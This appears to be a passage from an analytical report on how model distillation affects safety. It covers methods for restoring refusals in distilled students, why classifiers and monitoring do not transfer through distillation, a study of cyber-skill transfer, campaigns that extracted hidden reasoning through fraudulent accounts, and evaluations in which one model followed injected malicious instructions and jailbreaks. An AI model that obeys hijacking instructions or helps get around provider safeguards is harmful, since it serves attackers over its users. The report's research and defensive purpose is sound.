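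where $M$ is the set of chosen layers and $\gamma$ is the weight of the penalty, here 0.5. If a layer's activations have moved by (3, 4) and the safety direction is (1, 0), then $d_\ell$ is 3 and the penalty is based on 9. The movement of 4 in the other direction costs nothing, so the student can use it to learn.

For the 7B model, penalising five of its 28 layers was enough. For the 3B model, penalising seven layers hardly helped because the deeper layers kept shifting, so the team extended the penalty to 14 layers.

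| Model | Harmful answers | Safety knowledge (SafetyBench) | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, original | 10.0% | 69.1% | 29.7% | 4.2% |
| 3B, plain SFT | 20.3% | 57.9% | 28.6% | 5.8% |
| 3B, with penalty | 10.0% | 69.6% | 25.9% | 3.8% |
| 7B, original | 13.3% | 79.5% | 33.3% | 10.4% |
| 7B, plain SFT | 25.3% | 76.5% | 35.7% | 10.8% |
| 7B, with penalty | 11.3% | 79.4% | 31.3% | 15.0% |

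The safety scores returned to their starting level. Zhu and colleagues also report that the penalty preserves reasoning, but plain SFT had barely improved these models' reasoning, so there was little gain to preserve. With the penalty, both models scored lower on GPQA than before any training. A fair test would need a student like s1.1, which improved a lot from training on its traces.

The answers are less reassuring than the scores. The 7B model became safer mainly because it wrote reasoning traces for fewer harmful prompts. The share of its answers with a trace fell from 60% to 18%, and 42% of the answers that still had one were harmful. The 3B model always wrote a trace, but 181 of its 300 answers got stuck in repetitive loops. The judge counted these as refusals, although 56 of them contained some harmful material.

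The results also varied erratically with the weight. In the 3B model, a weight of 0.05 gave 10.3% harmful answers, 0.1 gave 18.0% and 0.5 gave 10.0%. The team used the same 300 prompts to choose the layers and to report the outcome, which probably makes the method look better than it is. The penalty raised the training time from about 1 GPU-hour to 4 for the 3B model and from 15 to 20 for the 7B model, on top of the unpenalised trial run.

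### A model that teaches itself to refuse

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, which providers of proprietary models usually hide. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement by making the teacher from the student itself. They compute a refusal direction from 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions, then add it to the model's activations at one layer as it generates text. This teacher refuses nearly everything. Asked "Who is Larry Page?", the steered Llama-3.2-3B replied that it couldn't give guidance on illegal or harmful activities.

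Copying such a teacher wholesale would obviously ruin the student, so SafeSteer copies only its use of 50 tokens. To find them, the steered teacher writes the first few words of several refusals to each harmless instruction. At each position, the software compares the teacher's probability for every token with the unsteered model's,

$$\Delta(v) = \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{p_{\text{original}}(v)}$$

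and gives one vote to each of the 200 tokens with the largest difference. The 50 tokens with the most votes form the safety set $S$. If the refusals are only one token long, the set fills with openings such as "Sorry". With five to seven tokens, it also includes words such as "illegal" and "unethical".

The student then writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts. At every position, the loss compares student and teacher on the safety tokens alone:

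$$L_t = \sum_{v \in S} p_{\text{student}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{student}}(v)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}$$

Because of the restriction, the loss pulls the student towards the teacher less strongly than it appears to. Over the whole vocabulary, the sum is smallest when the student matches the teacher exactly, but the term for a single token is smallest when the student's probability is $1/e$ (about 37%) of the teacher's. So if the teacher gives "cannot" a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.05, training pulls the student towards about 0.22. When Li and colleagues rescaled the 50 probabilities to sum to one, harmful answers became rarer in three of the four models, but general ability fell by up to 4.8 points.

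| Model | Harmful answers: before | Harmful answers: SafeSteer | General ability: before | General ability: SafeSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 0.9% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 1.5% | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% | 4.1% | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 3.5% | 63.6 | 63.2 |

(The safety figures average seven tests and the ability scores average five, with the model always choosing its most probable token.)

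SafeSteer beat five other methods on safety in both Qwen models. On the Llama models its gains were small and some of the other methods were safer, though the safest one on Llama-3.2-3B lowered ability by nearly 6 points. Another of the five, DPO on an equal mixture of helpfulness and safety pairs, raised the rate of harmful answers from 3.8% to 15.8% in Llama-3-8B, so Tang and Yen's good results with DPO evidently depend on the pairs or the model.

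The models also lost more ability when they sampled their answers at random. Llama-3.2-3B's general ability score fell from 60.1 to 55.6, and its competition maths score fell from 35.4% to 23.8%. The choice of tokens also matters a great deal. When the unsteered Llama-3-8B wrote the text used to select them, the set filled with paragraph breaks, and the trained student's rate of harmful answers on one test rose from 1% to 75%.

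The students didn't inherit the teacher's over-refusal. Qwen2.5-7B refused 2.7% of 805 ordinary instructions after training, compared with 1.4% before. But few of those instructions resemble dangerous ones, so this result is weak evidence of how the students would do on XSTest, where SafePath and STAR-1 did badly.

### Choosing a repair

All of these methods need the student's weights but not the proprietary teacher's, so anyone who has fine-tuned an open model can use them.

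| Method | What it needs | What it preserved | Important gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 short refusals | Little of the reasoning gain | Over-refusal, and mixing with reasoning data |
| SafeChain | 1,000 long safety traces | Most of the reasoning | Over-refusal, and why LIMO got no safer |
| SafePath and STAR-1 | Further safety training | Not willingness to answer harmless prompts | Inferred harm in larger students |
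| Generic DPO | Pairs of better and worse answers | Accuracy on technical questions | Students that write long traces |
| Safety-direction penalty | Activations and an unpenalised trial run | The original safety scores | Students that gain much from reasoning data |
| SafeSteer | 100 harmful prompts and a model that can refuse | Most general ability | Students that have lost their refusals |

SafeSteer's gap is the most frustrating because the method seems to offer the best trade-off. All four of its models already gave harmful answers to only 3% to 5% of the prompts, so it made safe models slightly safer. It might well work on a student like s1.1, because such students still recognise harmful requests, and Yong and Bach restored refusals by strengthening the activations for perceived harm. But SafeSteer needs a steered teacher that can refuse, and steering a badly damaged student may not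 produce one.

For now, a developer whose reasoning student has lost its refusals should probably start by mixing a modest number of safety traces into the reasoning data, along with harmless requests that sound dangerous. They should then measure reasoning, over-refusal and inferred harm together, because each of these repairs looks better when one of those measurements is left out.

Removing an unwanted disposition is a different problem from restoring refusals. Tang and Yen knew that their students had become more willing to put people at risk, and they had a test for it. Generic DPO helped without using that knowledge, but its data was still about safety, and so was the trait. A student that had learned to favour one company's products would probably need different training pairs, and nobody would think to write them until someone had noticed the bias.

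## Do dangerous skills spread without the safeguards around them?

A student model can learn a dangerous skill from its teacher's harmless answers, but it doesn't receive the protections that the provider runs outside the teacher's weights. The finished model's safety then depends heavily on what its own developer adds.

The refusals that developers try to restore after fine-tuning are only one of the protections on a proprietary model. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, from December 2025, lists the protections OpenAI was preparing for models with stronger hacking skills. The list includes training the model to refuse harmful requests. It also includes access controls, monitoring, and detection tools that block or reroute unsafe activity, which all work outside the model's weights.

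### What an answer leaves out

Suppose a user asks a proprietary model for a working attack on a hospital's network. A classifier, a separate program trained to sort text into categories, may stop the request before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the model may refuse. If the model answers, a second classifier may withhold the answer, and a monitoring team that notices several such requests may close the user's account.

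Refusals are the only safeguard that consists of text written by the main model. When a classifier blocks a request or response, the customer gets an error or a stock notice, which someone collecting training data would normally discard. A student model trained on thousands of these notices would learn only to write the notice. That behavior would be stored in the same weights as everything else the student learned, so later fine-tuning could weaken it like any other trained refusal.

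Account checks and monitoring are even harder to copy through fine-tuning, because they depend on who the customer is and on patterns across many accounts, and a single answer contains neither.

A toy calculation shows how much this can matter. Let $a$ be the probability that the model itself complies with a harmful request, and $c$ the probability that the classifiers then stop the answer. The service as a whole gives a harmful answer with probability

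$$u = a\,(1 - c)$$

With invented values of 5% for $a$ and 95% for $c$, the service would comply with 0.25% of harmful requests. A student that copied the teacher's refusals perfectly would still comply with 5%, which is 20 times the service's rate. If fine-tuning also weakened the student's refusals so that it complied half the time, its rate would be 200 times the service's. A provider that trusts its classifiers may also let the model answer more freely to reduce over-refusal, which would leave fewer refusals for a student to copy.

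The student's developer can also run classifiers on its own website. But once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without them, as with the separate content filter on Alpaca's demo. The same is true of open-weight models trained without a teacher, so I don't think the missing classifiers are a good argument against distillation in particular. Distillation adds to the danger mainly by making the open model more capable than it would otherwise be.

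### Why permitted work can teach dangerous skills

Any useful output from a teacher model demonstrates its skills, but the model refuses only when someone asks for something it shouldn't do. Someone who sends it only legitimate programming tasks will therefore collect thousands of examples of skilled work and almost no refusals.

In computer security, attackers and defenders often need the same skills. To fix a flaw in a program, a model has to find the faulty code, work out what input would trigger the fault, and test that input, all of which an attacker also has to do.

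Some requests are dangerous only because of who makes them. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, describes a Chinese military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit that worked with sensitive source code. Its researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside military networks. There is no reason for a model to refuse to summarise code, so only an account check could have stopped this, and American providers cannot monitor the resulting model inside those networks.

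### OpenAI's test of cyber skill transfer

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) described an internal study of how much of this skill a student model picks up. "Adversarial distillation" is the industry's term for training on a model's outputs without its provider's permission. The teacher, an "Astra-class" model from OpenAI's most capable line, worked on coding and defensive security tasks. Each training run started from the same pretrained student.

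One version of the student learned from what a user would normally see: the teacher's final answers, reasoning summaries, and tool use. The other also learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces, which OpenAI hides from customers. After this supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI gave both versions a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

The scores come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting known flaws in software such as browser components, and SEC-bench Pro also tests cyber skill. The inference budget is the amount of text a model may produce while working on a task, measured in weighted tokens.

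| Stage | Test | Inference budget | Student of visible output | Student of exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | ExploitBench | about 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| After SFT | SEC-bench Pro | about 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | ExploitBench | about 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | SEC-bench Pro | about 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | ExploitBench | about 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |

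After supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact traces generally did better, which fits the earlier evidence that traces pass on more capability than finished answers. After reinforcement learning, it was ahead only at the largest budget OpenAI tested, and the other student did better at smaller budgets, as OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) also reports.

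The length of the students' reasoning may explain the reversal. Going from the small budget to the large one raised the exact-trace student's ExploitBench score by 22.4 points, but the other student's by only 8.2. A student that has learned to work through a problem at length could easily use up a small budget before it finishes. If so, the result at the largest budget matters most for safety, because whoever runs an open model chooses the budget, and a determined attacker can pay for a large one.

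The table also shows that reinforcement learning raised the score of the student trained on visible output by 12.3 points on ExploitBench and 29.1 on SEC-bench Pro. That student then scored higher on both tests than the exact-trace student had before reinforcement learning. OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of cyber skills. That seems right, but a developer that can run its own reinforcement learning could apparently make up much of the difference without the traces.

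OpenAI used the visible output as its baseline, so the gap between the two students measures only what the hidden traces add. Measuring how much cyber skill came from the teacher at all would also require a student that got the same reinforcement learning but none of the teacher's text. OpenAI plans to repeat the work with other students and training methods, which is important because all of these results come from one starting model.

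Both tests also measure only skill. A high score on ExploitBench doesn't show whether the student would refuse a criminal who asked for the same exploit. The study therefore supports the claim that dangerous skills spread, but it doesn't test whether safeguards spread with them.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (January 2026) likewise found that open models can gain harmful capabilities from the outputs of a model with safeguards.

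OpenAI published its study along with new defences for its traces, so it had a reason to emphasise their value. In its own tests, attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% against those of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Despite these defences, a customer can still save the answers, the summaries and the record of tool use, which is all the first student had.

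### The reported campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

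These totals don't measure how much text went into training. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* cites the same Anthropic report's finding that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days. A relayed request might supply training data, or it might only give the customer an answer. But DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples to train R1's students, so even a small fraction of 180 million messages could matter a great deal.

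OpenAI's evidence is thinner. In February it told Congress it had seen activity suggesting that DeepSeek was trying to distill American models. In September it said it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. It attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the company wasn't sure a single actor was behind all of it.

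The 16,000 requests were "not necessarily successful", and OpenAI did not say how many succeeded or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, adds that the company offered no hard evidence for the attribution. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep account records private, but outsiders cannot check its claims without them.

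In July, before OpenAI's announcement, Moonshot responded to the Trump administration by denying that it had built its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and credited its own innovations. OpenAI had not yet reached a conclusion, and its president, Greg Brockman, thought it was "too early" to say, according to Tom's Hardware.

A group that included researchers from the University of Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute found some independent evidence of distillation by comparing open models' outputs with proprietary models' hidden reasoning on 90 questions. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* reports that Kimi K3's text was strikingly similar to traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol for certain prompts. The American open model Inkling and one of DeepSeek's models did not resemble Claude Opus in this way, which makes it less likely that all reasoning models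 sound alike. The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". As with other stylistic evidence of a model's origin, the similar text could have reached Kimi K3 by a less direct route.

The best evidence that Chinese organisations use American models' outputs comes from their own publications. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (November 2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

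The review shows that the practice has spread from academic experiments into industry. It doesn't show that these projects used fraudulent accounts, or that the most capable Chinese models got their dangerous skills this way. Most of the examples are ordinary engineering, and the researchers probably wouldn't have published them if they thought they had something to hide.

### Are distilled models "unlikely to retain" safeguards?

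Anthropic's February statement claimed that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the originals. OpenAI says a second model can learn frontier capabilities without inheriting the safeguards on them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by the leading American developers, wrote more cautiously in a brief the same month that distillation may lead to a loss of safeguards.

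The claim is too weak for external safeguards, since a student can't retain something that was never in its training data. It is roughly right for trained refusals, as a prediction about what SFT does by itself. R1's students were less safe than R1 on some tests, and R1's outright political refusals almost disappeared from their answers. But students copy refusals when the data contains enough of them, so the outcome depends on which prompts the collector sent and which answers they kept.

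The claim is weakest when applied to the models that companies release. A model that doesn't inherit its teacher's safeguards can still have some, because the company training it can add its own. DeepSeek gave R1 safety training but documented none for R1's students, which are the models it distilled in the strict sense. A company can therefore choose to give safety training to one model and not another, whatever text it trains them on.

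According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers were releasing near-frontier models without guardrails against misuse. If that's true, omitting guardrails was the developers' own choice, and the risk would remain even if they stopped using outputs from American models, though their models might be less capable.

American developers have an obvious interest in presenting distillation as a safety problem, because distillation lets competitors offer similar skills more cheaply and a national security threat gets more attention in Washington than a breach of contract. In the same document as its cyber study, OpenAI backed tighter export controls on chips and legislation that would let the government identify and sanction foreign actors who extract capabilities. 日本時事新聞 reports that new usage policies took effect the same day. They forbid customers to use OpenAI's models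 to write, grade or select training data for a replacement model, even on someone else's behalf.

Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's countermeasures might cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue, and that it has asked some legitimate developers to change how their software works. This suggests that the company takes the threat seriously, but not necessarily because it fears that dangerous skills will spread. A company that cared only about its lead over competitors might well do the same.

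None of this makes the claim false. The part about external safeguards follows from how SFT works, so readers can accept it without trusting Anthropic or OpenAI. The developers' interest matters more for claims that outsiders can't check, such as who ran a group of accounts and how much they gained.

### How much the accusers and the accused disagree about

Chinese officials mostly defend distillation. When US Commerce Department officials raised it at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, their Chinese counterparts called it a standard technique for developing AI. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. China has also accused Washington of "hegemonism" and argued that American firms do similar things.

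They have a point that the technique is standard. American companies routinely distill their own models, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defended distillation as an important principle of open-source AI. But the American complaint is mainly about permission and the use of fraudulent accounts. The technique being standard doesn't resolve that complaint or show whether the resulting models are safe.

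Estimates of how much distillation has helped Chinese models vary widely. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Researchers put China's lag behind the best American models at three to six months. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the lag could almost double without distillation.

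Khan's figure is a judgement, and nobody has the data to measure the real value. If it's correct, completely stopping distillation would delay the arrival of a given dangerous skill in Chinese open models by roughly another three to six months. That could be valuable if defenders used the time to fix their software. But it wouldn't keep the skill out of open models for long, and the models that acquired it would still need their own safeguards.

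### What government evaluations can and can't show

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, one of the accused firms. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

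That is strong evidence that R1-0528 was much easier to misuse, although DeepSeek has released newer models since. It is weak evidence about the cause, because the American models differed from R1-0528 in pretraining, reinforcement learning and safety training. A firm that did little safety training would get a bad score whether or not it had trained its model on ChatGPT's outputs.

How evaluators access the models can also affect the comparison. If they run an open model from downloaded weights but use a proprietary model through its developer's service, the proprietary model's score may partly reflect classifiers that the open model lacks. The scores fairly reflect what a criminal could get from each model, but it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to differences in training, let alone to distillation.

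Evaluations of dangerous skills have the same problem. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which also uses ExploitBench, found that GLM-5.3, another Chinese open model, was more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor. More reinforcement learning, a better base model or a teacher's traces could explain the improvement. OpenAI's study shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart by a final score, since the student trained on visible output surpassed the other student's earlier results after a little reinforcement learning.

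A direct test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the American outputs and one without, both then given the same safety training. A less conclusive test, which avoids a second training run, would measure cyber skill and refusals in copies the developer saved just before and just after training on the distilled data. Only the developer has those copies, and a company that denies distilling anyone's model is unlikely to share them.
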